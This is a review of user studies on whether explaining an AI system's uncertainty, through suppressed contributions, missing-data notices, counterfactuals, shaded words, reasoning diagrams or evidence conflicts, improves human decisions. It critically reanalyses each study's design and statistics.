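Wang and colleagues recruited online workers to act as quality inspectors who accepted wines scoring above 50 and rejected the rest. The analysis included 131 of the 147 workers who passed a screening quiz and finished the study. Each participant used two of five versions of the system and judged 15 wines with each version. One version gave no explanation. The other four listed each property's contribution in the ordinary way, with its uncertainty, with suppression, or with both.

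All five versions displayed the uncertainty of the alcohol and vinegar readings and of the final score, so every participant knew which two inputs were unreliable. The experiment tested whether it helps to also show how that unreliability affects the score. Because every version identified the unreliable inputs, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of telling people about them.

| Explanation | Time per wine | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust (−3 to +3) |
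|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contributions | 15.3 s | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Contributions with their uncertainty | 18.3 s | 12.0 | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Suppressed contributions | No significant difference from ordinary | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Suppressed contributions with remaining uncertainty | No significant difference from ordinary | 13.6 | 1.87 |

People took about 20% longer when they were shown the uncertainty of each contribution, with no measurable benefit. They made slightly, but not significantly, fewer correct decisions than with the ordinary explanation, and they did not trust the system more or find it more helpful. One summary early in the paper states that this display improved trust, but neither the results nor the paper's conclusion support that.

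The evidence for suppression is stronger but less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues report that suppression alone led to significantly more correct decisions than the ordinary explanation, but their overview of the hypotheses lists the difference as not significant. They also conclude that suppression improved "decision quality", meaning how close a participant's estimated score came to the true one. This held when they pooled the two suppressed versions and compared them with the two unsuppressed ones, but neither suppressed version was significantly better than the ordinary explanation when tested separately. The gains in trust are clearer and hold for both suppressed versions.

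The bigger problem is that the system was never wrong. Wang and colleagues chose only wines whose predicted and true scores fell on the same side of 50, so anyone who copied the system would have got all 15 right, while participants got 12 to 14. Anything that made them follow the system more closely would therefore have improved their decisions, even if they understood the uncertainty no better.

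Participants agreed with the system on 84% of wines with the ordinary explanation and on 93% with suppression, an increase of nearly 9 points. If they would have agreed at the same rates whether or not the system was right, the gain in correct decisions would be roughly 9 × (2a − 1) points, where a is the system's accuracy. Suppression would then add about 5 points with a system that is right 80% of the time, less than 2 at 60%, and nothing at 50%.

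The choice of wines also made the displayed uncertainty overstate the system's risk of error. The wines were borderline, with predicted scores about two points from the cutoff on average, and the system's interval spanned the cutoff for 29 of the 30. If a wine has a predicted score of 52 and a 90% interval of ±3, its true score should fall below the cutoff of 50 about one time in seven, so the system should get about four of 30 such wines wrong. The researchers had removed these errors, so the system got none wrong, and participants who took the uncertainty seriously were reacting to a risk that was no longer there.

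Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the system accurate, because people need feedback and many cases to learn when a system fails, and the study gave no feedback during the main task. The researchers expect that suppressed explanations would also raise trust in wrong predictions, which should worry designers most. The experiment shows that people follow a system more readily when its explanation makes the uncertainty look smaller, but it is still unknown whether they would notice the system's mistakes.

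### How people read the extra uncertainty

Interviews with 12 people, nearly all of them students, help explain why showing the uncertainty did so little. Some understood more. One participant had thought the uncertainty of the final score was a random guess until she saw which properties it came from. But another in effect counted the same uncertainty twice, thinking the score had become less certain when the display had only broken its uncertainty into parts.

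Participants also used the same ranges in opposite ways. Some looked at the worst case and rejected the wine, while another accepted a borderline wine because its score might be above 50. One woman believed that a low vinegar reading should raise the score, but the system gave it a contribution of −0.1. When she saw that this figure was uncertain by 1.0, she raised her own estimate by one point. She used the uncertainty as a reason to keep her opinion, as participants in Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiments seem to have done with wide price ranges.

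People's tolerance for uncertainty may also affect how much they rely on the system. Among people who saw the uncertainty of each contribution, those who said they tolerate uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the system's by about 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for the others. This was an exploratory analysis with a short questionnaire, so it is only weak evidence that the same display could increase some people's reliance and reduce other people's.

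The results fit older work on applications that infer a user's situation from sensors. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Lim and Dey found in 2011 that explanations raised trust when the application was fairly certain and lowered it when the application was very uncertain, even if it was behaving correctly. Lower trust is appropriate if a very uncertain application is also wrong more often, so this finding alone doesn't show whether explaining the uncertainty was a mistake.

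### Gaps in charts

Researchers who study data visualization face the same choice between hiding a missing value and marking an estimate. In *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people to use scatterplots to build a portfolio from 81 anonymized stocks. The researchers had deleted some of the stocks' values. For nine participants, the plot left out any stock that lacked one of the two values being plotted, and a note showed how many stocks were hidden. The other nine saw those stocks plotted with an estimate of the missing value and an error bar.

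The note said that data were missing but not which data. Six of the nine people who saw it had trouble working out which stocks or figures were affected, and several had to abandon their original strategy. People who saw estimates could check whether a doubtful stock followed the general trend and then decide whether to keep it. They spoke more confidently about their choices than people who saw the note, but their ratings of mental effort were not significantly different.

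Song and colleagues did not measure whether the choices were good, and more confidence doesn't mean better portfolios. They also did not explain what the error bars meant. Each bar showed the standard deviation among the three most similar stocks, a weak basis for an estimate. Four participants wanted a stated level, such as a 95% confidence interval, and one said he might then be more willing to pick such a stock. That could be a mistake if the interval were based on only three similar stocks.

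An earlier experiment by Song and Szafir, which Song and colleagues describe, did measure accuracy. Participants compared values and judged trends in charts of data over time. When the charts left out missing values, participants were less confident, had a lower opinion of the data and sometimes gave wrong answers. This is some of the best evidence that handling gaps visibly can prevent errors, but the errors were in reading charts. A clinician must also decide how much to rely on a prediction.

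Song and colleagues also found that participants disagreed about how much detail to show. Five of the 18 wanted information about missing values only on request. One was content to know that a value was missing and wanted to see the estimate only for stocks that interested him. A clinical system could similarly limit detail by marking every imputed value discreetly and giving a full message only when the missing value could change the recommendation.

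### The experiment nobody seems to have run

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on how people respond to AI errors. The closest to a test of a missing-data notice is a study by Kaate et al. of AI-generated personas, fictional customers that product designers can question. The persona made up an answer to an unanswerable question, and a mention of having no data was the clue to the error. The researchers recorded whether users adopted the answer.

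That measures reliance on answers that are always wrong, so a notice that made people reject every answer would score perfectly. The wine experiment had the opposite problem, because a display that made people accept every answer would have scored perfectly. To find out whether a notice improves decisions, researchers need to test it with a system that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong when data are missing.

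Studies of missing-data notices would need to distinguish the effect of the stated reason from the effect of general wariness. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but" improved accuracy even though the researchers had attached it to right and wrong answers equally often. A notice about a missing blood test could likewise make clinicians more careful even if they don't use the information about the test. One group should therefore see only a general warning, while another is told which test is missing. If naming the test helps, the second group should do better mainly for patients whose decision depends on that test.

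In the demand-forecasting experiments described earlier, people did better once they knew which inputs an algorithm used, which gives some reason to expect that telling people about missing data would also help. But the list of inputs in those experiments was the same for every prediction, whereas a clinician would have to notice that a particular estimate lacks a value the system normally has.

Hospitals could test this with old records. Researchers would hide a known test result, show doctors the system's estimate with or without a notice that the result is missing, and ask whether they would treat, wait or order the test. They could then score each decision against the hidden result. Haitjema and colleagues already hid and revealed values in this way, so they would mainly need to add a group that sees no notice and ask every doctor for a treatment decision.

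## Do explanations of why this particular answer is uncertain help?

Software can produce a notice about a missing blood test just by checking whether a field is empty. But an answer can also be uncertain when the patient's record is complete, and the software then has to identify the source of the uncertainty to explain it. Researchers have built methods that do this by changing the inputs, dividing the uncertainty among them, marking doubtful parts of an answer or describing conflicts in the evidence. People often like these explanations and sometimes understand the system better with them, but few of the experiments tested whether the explanations improved decisions.

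### What would have raised the system's confidence?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $45,000 instead of $30,000. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, apply this idea to confidence scores. Their method searches for an input that moves the score past a chosen target without changing the prediction. Among the inputs that qualify, it picks the one that minimizes

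distance from the actual input + gap between the new confidence score and the target

One of their examples uses a model that predicts whether someone earns less than $50,000. The person is 63, married, has a high-school education and works 12 hours a week. The model predicts an income below $50,000 for each of three occupations, but its confidence varies with the occupation.

| Occupation | Probability of an income below $50,000 | Confidence score shown |
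|---|---|---|
| Manager | 65% | 30.1% |
| Skilled specialty | 71% | 42.1% |
| Service | 79% | 57.8% |

Suppose the person is a manager and the user asks what would have raised the model's confidence above 45%. Changing the occupation to a skilled specialty raises it to only 42.1%. Changing it to service raises it to 57.8% without changing the prediction. The explanation is therefore "Confidence would have been 57.8% if the occupation had been service instead of manager."

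The two columns of percentages differ because of how the researchers define confidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), gives the formula

confidence score = |2P − 1|

where P is the model's probability for either of the two answers. The score is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, not the chance that the prediction is right. Someone who mistook 30.1% for that chance would bet on the opposite answer, even though the model gives its own answer a 65% chance.

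The explanation accurately describes the model, which is less confident when it predicts a low income for a manager than for a service worker. But it doesn't help the user become more certain about this person, who is a manager. It could change her decision if she suspected that the recorded job was wrong, for instance because the person had recently changed jobs.

Requiring the prediction to stay the same can also hide the most important possibility, which is that new information would reverse it. For the patient with no blood test, a negative result would raise the system's confidence in "no disease", while a positive one would reverse the prediction. A search with this requirement would return only the negative result, although the clinician needs to know about both.

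Le and colleagues tested their explanations on 180 online workers, half with the income model and half with a model that predicts whether employees will quit. For each model, 30 people saw a table of counterfactuals, 30 saw a graph of how confidence changes as one input varies, and 30 saw no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for a correct choice and lost two for a wrong one.

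Both kinds of explanation improved scores significantly. Based on the effect sizes in the 2022 version, a randomly chosen participant given a graph outscored one given no explanation about 81% of the time in the income study and over 90% of the time in the employee study, counting ties as half. The difference between tables and graphs was not significant.

We can learn little from this comparison about what a counterfactual adds to a confidence score, because the people who saw no explanation also saw no confidence scores. They had to guess which occupation made the model most confident, while those who saw an explanation could often read the answer from it and apply it to a similar person. A fairer control group would have seen the confidence score for each example without the counterfactuals.

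Participants who saw explanations also said they trusted the model more. Some of this evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. In the income study, the effect of tables on trust has a size of 0.21 and a p-value below 0.001. With 30 people per group, an effect that small would normally give a p-value of about 0.16. The reported value makes sense if the analysis treated each person's eight trust ratings as independent, which they are not. The other three effects on trust are large enough to remain significant without that assumption. But participants never learned whether the model's predictions were right, so they had no evidence that it deserved more trust.

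The participants' written comments show how counterfactuals can mislead. When the employee data used numbers for categories such as job level, many people assumed that a higher level always meant the model was more confident. This assumption accounted for 95% of the errors on such inputs among people who saw tables and 78% among those who saw graphs. Others were reluctant to generalize. One participant saw how pay affected the model's confidence for a sales representative but would not apply the pattern to a laboratory technician. The pattern did apply to both jobs in this simple model, but such caution could have been wise with a more complicated one.

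### Understanding the model and catching its mistakes

Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions for future work. Papantonis and Belle measured both understanding and decisions in *Why not both?* (2023), but their explanations gave reasons for the model's prediction, not for its uncertainty. They asked 112 online workers to judge whether people earned more than $100,000. Participants first answered on their own, then saw the model's advice and gave a final answer. The model was right on 75% of the cases selected for the study.

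Each of four groups saw everything the previous group saw, plus something more.

| What participants saw | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Plus the model's confidence | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Plus how often the model is right when it gives each answer | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| Plus how much each fact influenced the prediction | 76.7% | 78.3% |

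The groups' final scores differed by at most two points, well within the margin of error. The first group improved most, but it started lowest and so had the most room to improve.

Explanations did help people understand the model. In a test at the end, 64% of those who had seen explanations could say which fact mattered most to the model's prediction about a particular person, compared with nobody in the other groups. People with explanations were also better at working out what the model would predict and which changes would alter its prediction. But they were no better at recognizing when a prediction was wrong, which matters most for deciding whether to follow it.

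Papantonis and Belle also suggest that explanations may have caused some over-reliance. When both the participant and the model were confident, accuracy in the group with explanations fell by about five points after the advice, which the researchers consider statistically significant. The group that saw the same information without explanations had the same average drop, though with a slightly wider margin of error. The drop could therefore be due to something else on the screen, or to chance.

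### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

A list like the one Papantonis and Belle used for predictions can also show which inputs make an answer uncertain. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) use a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and predicts a diagnosis from them. They then train a second component to rebuild the original data from those numbers. This component learns from the same patients as the predictor, so it should make larger errors on patients unlike them, for whom the prediction is also more likely to be wrong.

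The method calculates the error for each input and weights it by how much that input matters to the prediction:

contribution to uncertainty = error in rebuilding the input × the input's share of total importance

An error of 0.8 in an input that accounts for 60% of the importance would contribute 0.48. The total uncertainty is the sum of these contributions, so the explanation and the score come from the same calculation. But the total is not a probability of error, and a user would need to know what range of values is normal.

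In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48, sex 0.24 and alcohol 0.11. An oncologist who saw this commented that a doctor must know how much the man smokes, not just whether he does. This is how a stated reason should work, because it points to missing information that the doctor could get by asking the patient.

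But the oncologist supplied the most useful part of that reason. The calculation showed only that the network had rebuilt an important input poorly, not that a more detailed answer about smoking would make the prediction more certain. Sex was the second-largest contributor, and there is no obvious follow-up question about it.

For images, the method highlights the regions that contribute most to the uncertainty. In a picture of a blood cell that the model misclassified, it highlighted the nucleus, whose indented shape was unusual for the predicted cell type. A specialist could then take a second look at the nucleus.

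Wang, Duell and colleagues showed nine blood-cell images to five medical experts. The model was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had changed their confidence in the prediction.

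Before seeing explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance, but no group judged the images without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced it. Half of the 30 responses concerned wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, where relying on the score would have encouraged the mistake. The researchers chose these errors deliberately, and they should make up a smaller share of mistakes in practice. In the researchers' tests on a large set of blood-cell images, a random wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a random right one about 93% of the time.

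The explanations tended to increase experts' confidence in right predictions and reduce it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and in four of those 15 responses the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction. All four times, the expert said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. An explanation that matches people's own doubts can apparently make them more willing to believe the system's answer.

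Five experts are too few to support general conclusions. Even if the 30 responses had been independent, the true rate of agreement with such errors could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The real margin is probably wider, because the same people judged the same six images. A single trusting expert could have accounted for half of the 12 agreements. The study had no group that looked at the images again without the explanation, so some of the changes in confidence may have come from extra thought. The experts never gave a new diagnosis after seeing the explanation, so it is unknown whether it would have improved their decisions.

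### Marking doubtful words and steps

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, some more doubtful than others. A single confidence score for the whole answer cannot show the user which ones to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared such a score with two ways of marking where an answer is uncertain.

The experiment included 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. Participants could open the links in its answers or search the web before deciding. The researchers divided them into four groups of 48:

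- One group saw the answers with no information about uncertainty.
- For another, a red bar showed the model's own estimate of the uncertainty of its whole answer.
- A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with the model's estimate of the uncertainty of each.
- The fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. They could hover over a word to see the figure, or hide the shading on words below a chosen level.

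The researchers calculated each word's uncertainty from the probabilities that the model assigned as it wrote. Language models write in pieces called tokens, and a long word may contain several. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities in each word and converted the result back into a probability. For example, if a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this average is 0.6, so the word's uncertainty is 40%.

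| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Uncertainty of each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Uncertainty of each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI than showing no uncertainty did. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Because the AI was right exactly half the time, the extra right answers and the extra wrong ones cancelled out.

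Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people, plausibly because a wrong answer with only a few red words could look as if someone had checked the rest. A basic weakness of this kind of shading is that a word's probability is an unreliable guide to whether the claim is true. A model that could equally well write "fever" or "high temperature" may give each a low probability even when the symptom is not in doubt. It can also state something false in very predictable words. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

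The reasoning diagram did not significantly change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. The reported rate of clicking on links fell from 56% to 32%, and of web searches from 34% to 25%. More people in this group also said they had based their answers on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues think participants may have used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere, which would be risky if the model's estimates of its uncertainty were wrong.

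With the diagram, people searched the web on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong, about the same as the overall rate in the group with no uncertainty information. When the AI was right, they searched on only 16%, so the diagram may have mainly reduced unnecessary searches. However, this did not lead to more correct answers, and the researchers report a significant interaction between display type and the AI's correctness only for link use, not for web searches.

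Perhaps reduced checking did no measurable harm because checking didn't help much on such hard questions. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. Searching can help more on other questions. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, people with a search engine and no AI answered 74% correctly, so a display that discouraged searching could have lowered accuracy there.

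These results can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because each level used a different display and a different method of measuring uncertainty. The single score and the reasoning steps relied on the model's self-reported confidence, while the words relied on its token probabilities. The diagram also organized the arguments for and against the answer, which could make people less inclined to look elsewhere even without any percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice and that forcing them into one format would be artificial. That is a good reason to compare the displays as complete products, but isolating the effect of the uncertainty itself would require showing another group the same diagram without the percentages.

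One of their exploratory results is also hard to interpret. They write that the diagram narrowed the gap between people's confidence in themselves and in the AI, partly by raising confidence in the AI. But in their main analysis, average confidence in the AI was lowest in the diagram group, though the groups did not differ significantly. There is better evidence that people's confidence in their own answers fell.

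Other studies summarized by Villavicencio and colleagues had mixed results. A study by He and colleagues (2025) found that showing users the steps behind a language model's decision helped them think critically, but it also increased mental effort and did not improve performance. Lee and Tok (2025) found that people could do better when a display showed uncertainty as distance on a map of cases. Such a map can show that a case is unlike the others, which is closer to a reason for the uncertainty than a shaded word is.

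Marking uncertain words may work differently in computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) studied how highlighting uncertain tokens affects programmers who use AI to complete their code. The title warns against relying only on generation probability, the measure Villavicencio and colleagues used for words. A model may give a variable's name a low probability because many other names would work equally well. But programmers can often check a highlighted part by running the code, whereas a lay person has no comparable test for a medical claim.

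### Explaining which evidence conflicts

Shading a word or reasoning step shows where an answer is doubtful but not why. A written explanation can give the cause, such as two sources that contradict each other. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed CLUE, a method for generating such explanations when a language model checks a claim against several passages of evidence.

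Suppose a fact-checker uses a model to assess the claim that a town's tap water is unsafe. The water company reports a lead level below the legal limit, and a newspaper reports one above it. The model might judge the claim true with 55% confidence. An explanation that quotes both levels might lead the fact-checker to find out when and where each sample was taken.

CLUE finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or contradict each other, then uses them to explain the model's uncertainty. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on a chatbot that they can only question through a website. The researchers compared CLUE with asking the model to explain its uncertainty without pointing it to particular phrases.

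Sun and colleagues compared the two with three language models and two sets of claims. CLUE's explanations tracked the models' uncertainty more closely and matched their verdicts better. Human raters also found them more helpful, more informative, less repetitive and more consistent with the evidence. These ratings suggest that people prefer specific explanations to vague ones, but the ratings don't show that anyone judged more claims correctly.

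A clear account of a conflict may leave people unsure. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a small test in which four language-technology researchers judged 20 claims with conflicting evidence and often answered "unsure". Accurate background information about the media outlets behind the evidence made their answers more accurate, but background that included AI-generated text tended to mislead them.

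A sample of four people is too small to establish how large such effects are, but the result makes sense. In the tap water example, a reader who knows that the two reports disagree still doesn't know which one to believe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also covers the work on CLUE, notes that fact-checkers want help both reconciling conflicting evidence and judging how reliable the sources are. An explanation of the conflict mainly helps with the first. It could still save fact-checkers time by identifying which two sources to compare, but an experiment could only measure this if it let them look the sources up.

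### Which studies tested decisions?

The studies are hard to compare because they measured different things. "Reliance" in the table means either what people did with the advice or what they said they did.

| Study | Understanding of the system | Reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, counterfactuals | Improved | Not measured | Not measured |
| Papantonis and Belle, reasons for the prediction | Improved | Measured by asking; no clear overall difference between groups | No clear improvement over showing confidence |
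| Wang, Duell and colleagues, uncertainty of each image region | Not measured | Agreement measured only before the explanation | Not measured |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, marked words or reasoning steps | Perceived transparency only; no significant change | Higher with marked words | No significant change |
| Sun and colleagues, conflicts in the evidence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

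Better understanding is the most consistent benefit, but the tests of understanding did not closely resemble making a decision. In the study by Le and colleagues, a participant could get full marks by learning that the model is more confident about service workers than about managers. That would not tell them whether a particular manager earns less than $50,000, or whether the model's lower confidence is justified.

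Only Villavicencio and colleagues compared the final accuracy of people who saw a single uncertainty score with that of people who saw a more specific account of the uncertainty, in this case a reasoning diagram. The diagram group answered 64.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for the score group. The diagram group also reported using links less often. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives a range for the diagram's effect on accuracy, from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of ten. Reliably detecting a five-point gain would take about 180 people per group, nearly four times as many as the study had.

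## Can a stated reason give false assurance?

Several of the displays described so far made people less careful with the AI's output, when a reason for low confidence should make them more careful. People agreed more often with wrong medical answers when red shading marked the doubtful words, checked less when a diagram showed the uncertainty of each reasoning step, and trusted a wine-rating system more when its explanation played down the unreliable readings. An experiment from 2003 suggests that this may happen because people forgive a system's errors once they think they know what causes them.

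### Knowing why the aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. A simulated "contrast detector" gave its own verdict. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, describes the design. In all, 219 students judged 200 slides. The instructions explained how the detector worked and warned that it was not always accurate. One version made half as many errors as the participants in the first study, and another made twice as many. In the second study, some students saw a running bar graph of the detector's errors and their own. In the third, students saw the detector's error total after 100 slides.

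The students at first trusted the detector. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even the reliable version and relied on their own judgement, unless the researchers had told them why it might go wrong. The explanation read, "Since shading from a tree sometimes take human-like forms, mistakes can be made". Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the detector more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

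Whether the extra reliance helps depends on which detector the student has. Suppose a student working alone gets 20 of 100 slides wrong, the good detector gets 10 wrong, and the bad one gets 40 wrong. If the student defers to the detector on some slides but can't tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, the expected number of errors is as follows.

| Decisions left to the detector | Errors with the good detector | Errors with the bad detector |
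|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 26 |
| 60% | 14 | 32 |

The same rise in reliance prevents three errors with the good detector and causes six with the other. The students had been too quick to give up on the good detector, and the explanation corrected that. But the sentence about trees doesn't say how often the detector fails, so a student can't use it to work out which of the two detectors she is using.

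The explanation may have made the errors seem limited to a known cause. If a student is told that a tree's shadow caused a mistake, she sees no reason to doubt the detector on a slide of open ground. That inference is sensible if shadows cause most of the mistakes. But suppose they cause only 15 of the bad detector's 40 errors. The student has then stopped worrying about the other 25, which are still more than she would have made alone.

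The explanation also covered the detector's errors in general, whereas a stated reason for low confidence applies to a particular output. If students had seen a message only on slides where a shadow had confused the detector, they would have known when to overrule it and might have been more selective. So the experiment is a warning mainly about messages that stay the same from case to case, such as a notice that "results may be less accurate when data are incomplete".

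### Reasons with nothing in them

The students might have reacted the same way to any explanation. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which someone asked people at a copying machine for permission to go first. The request came with no reason, an empty reason (having to make copies) or a real one (being in a rush).

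| Reason given | Agreed, for 5 pages | Agreed, for 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

People often cite the first column, where the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Each group had only about 15 people, so the difference between 60% and 93% is five people. The second column matters more for high-stakes decisions because it covers the larger favour, where only the real reason had an effect. If clinicians behave the same way, they might accept an empty message on a routine case but not on a serious one.

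In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that recommends food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as the real ones. The comparison is rough because each group had only ten people, and the study measured reported trust, not whether people followed the recommendations.

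An empty reason for uncertainty is easy to write by accident. "Confidence is low because of limitations in the available data" sounds like a reason even though it would apply to the patient with no blood test, the unfamiliar 19-year-old and almost any other patient.

Experienced people with something to win also respond to an explanation's surface features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' guesses, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before settling on a final answer. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were signs that an AI was right. But the players gave weight to other things, such as whether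 the explanation superficially resembled the question or contained quotations, which a language model can produce whether or not its answer is right.

However, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues did not write the explanations or assign them at random, so agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Still, a player can compare a specific clue with the question, which isn't possible with an empty reason.

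### What one admitted limit implies about the others

A clinician who has seen a dozen notices about missing tests may reasonably take an estimate without one to mean that nothing is wrong. But software that checks for empty fields can't detect that a patient is unlike anyone in the training records. The more reliably the software reports one kind of problem, the more the absence of a notice reassures her about the others.

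There is little direct evidence that people reason this way. The closest comes from *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), which studied what happens when lay users learn about a model's limitations. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK evaluated an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. For each image, every participant saw a melanoma score, a map of the regions that influenced it, and a reliability score indicating how familiar this sort of image was to the model.

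The groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One group saw no examples. Others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. For every image, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with how well the AI had performed, using six benchmarks.

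After the researchers allowed for differences in background, the group that learned about the limitation differed from the group with no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The two groups did not differ reliably on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Ventura and colleagues describe the effects as inconsistent.

Even that may overstate the disclosure's effect, because one group had also seen two examples and the other had seen none. Another group saw the same mix of examples without being told about rotation and blurring, so comparing it with the disclosure group isolates the disclosure's effect. The researchers found no significant difference between these two groups. The study therefore gives no clear sign that admitting a limitation made trust more accurate or created false assurance. To test for false assurance directly,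 researchers could ask participants what other faults they expect the system to have, or compare their trust in outputs that carry no warning.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered far more than what they had learned in advance. Each participant got one of five sets of images. The sets explained on average about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from the benchmark, while the information given beforehand explained roughly 3%. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself. If everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100 whatever they see, and the AI is right on 75% of the images in one set and 95% in another, the gap is 5 points for the first set and 25 for the second. The set then explains all the variation in the gap, even though it had no effect on anyone's trust. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

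Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 images either. But participants did not see the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The trivia players found out whether they had scored, and their error rate on questions they answered with AI help fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds.

### Reasons that people don't read

None of this matters if people don't read the message. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered by accident how often that happens. Their participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from data on each student's grades, background and finances, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw highlighting, a bar chart or a text showing which facts had influenced the suggestion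 most.

In part of the study, the researchers tested participants' attention by hiding an instruction in one of the explanations. It told them to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The 283 participants in the analysis spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It appeared on the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People have little reason to read on when the AI confirms an answer they already found obvious. The timings support this interpretation. People took 46% less time over their final choice when the AI agreed with them, and about four times as long with a text explanation as with none. So they did read some of the explanations, mostly when they could learn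 something from them.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. Spillner and colleagues think participants must have picked up something useful from the suggestions and explanations even at a glance. The suggestions alone could account for the gain, because the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, so copying it every time would have given a score of 73.3%.

It is also somewhat reasonable for users to skip the explanation when they agree with the AI. If the participants' errors and the AI's were independent, an answer on which both agreed would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59% of the time, so spending a few seconds reading the explanation could help. In practice, people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same cases, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.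 A reason for low confidence is most useful when both have made the same mistake, but users are least likely to read it then because they already agree with the AI.

An explanation can reassure people who notice it but don't read it. They learn nothing about the case, but they get the impression that the system can explain its recommendations.

### Explanations that make every answer more convincing

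Studies of ordinary explanations, which justify an answer, provide stronger evidence that an explanation can persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their performance further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

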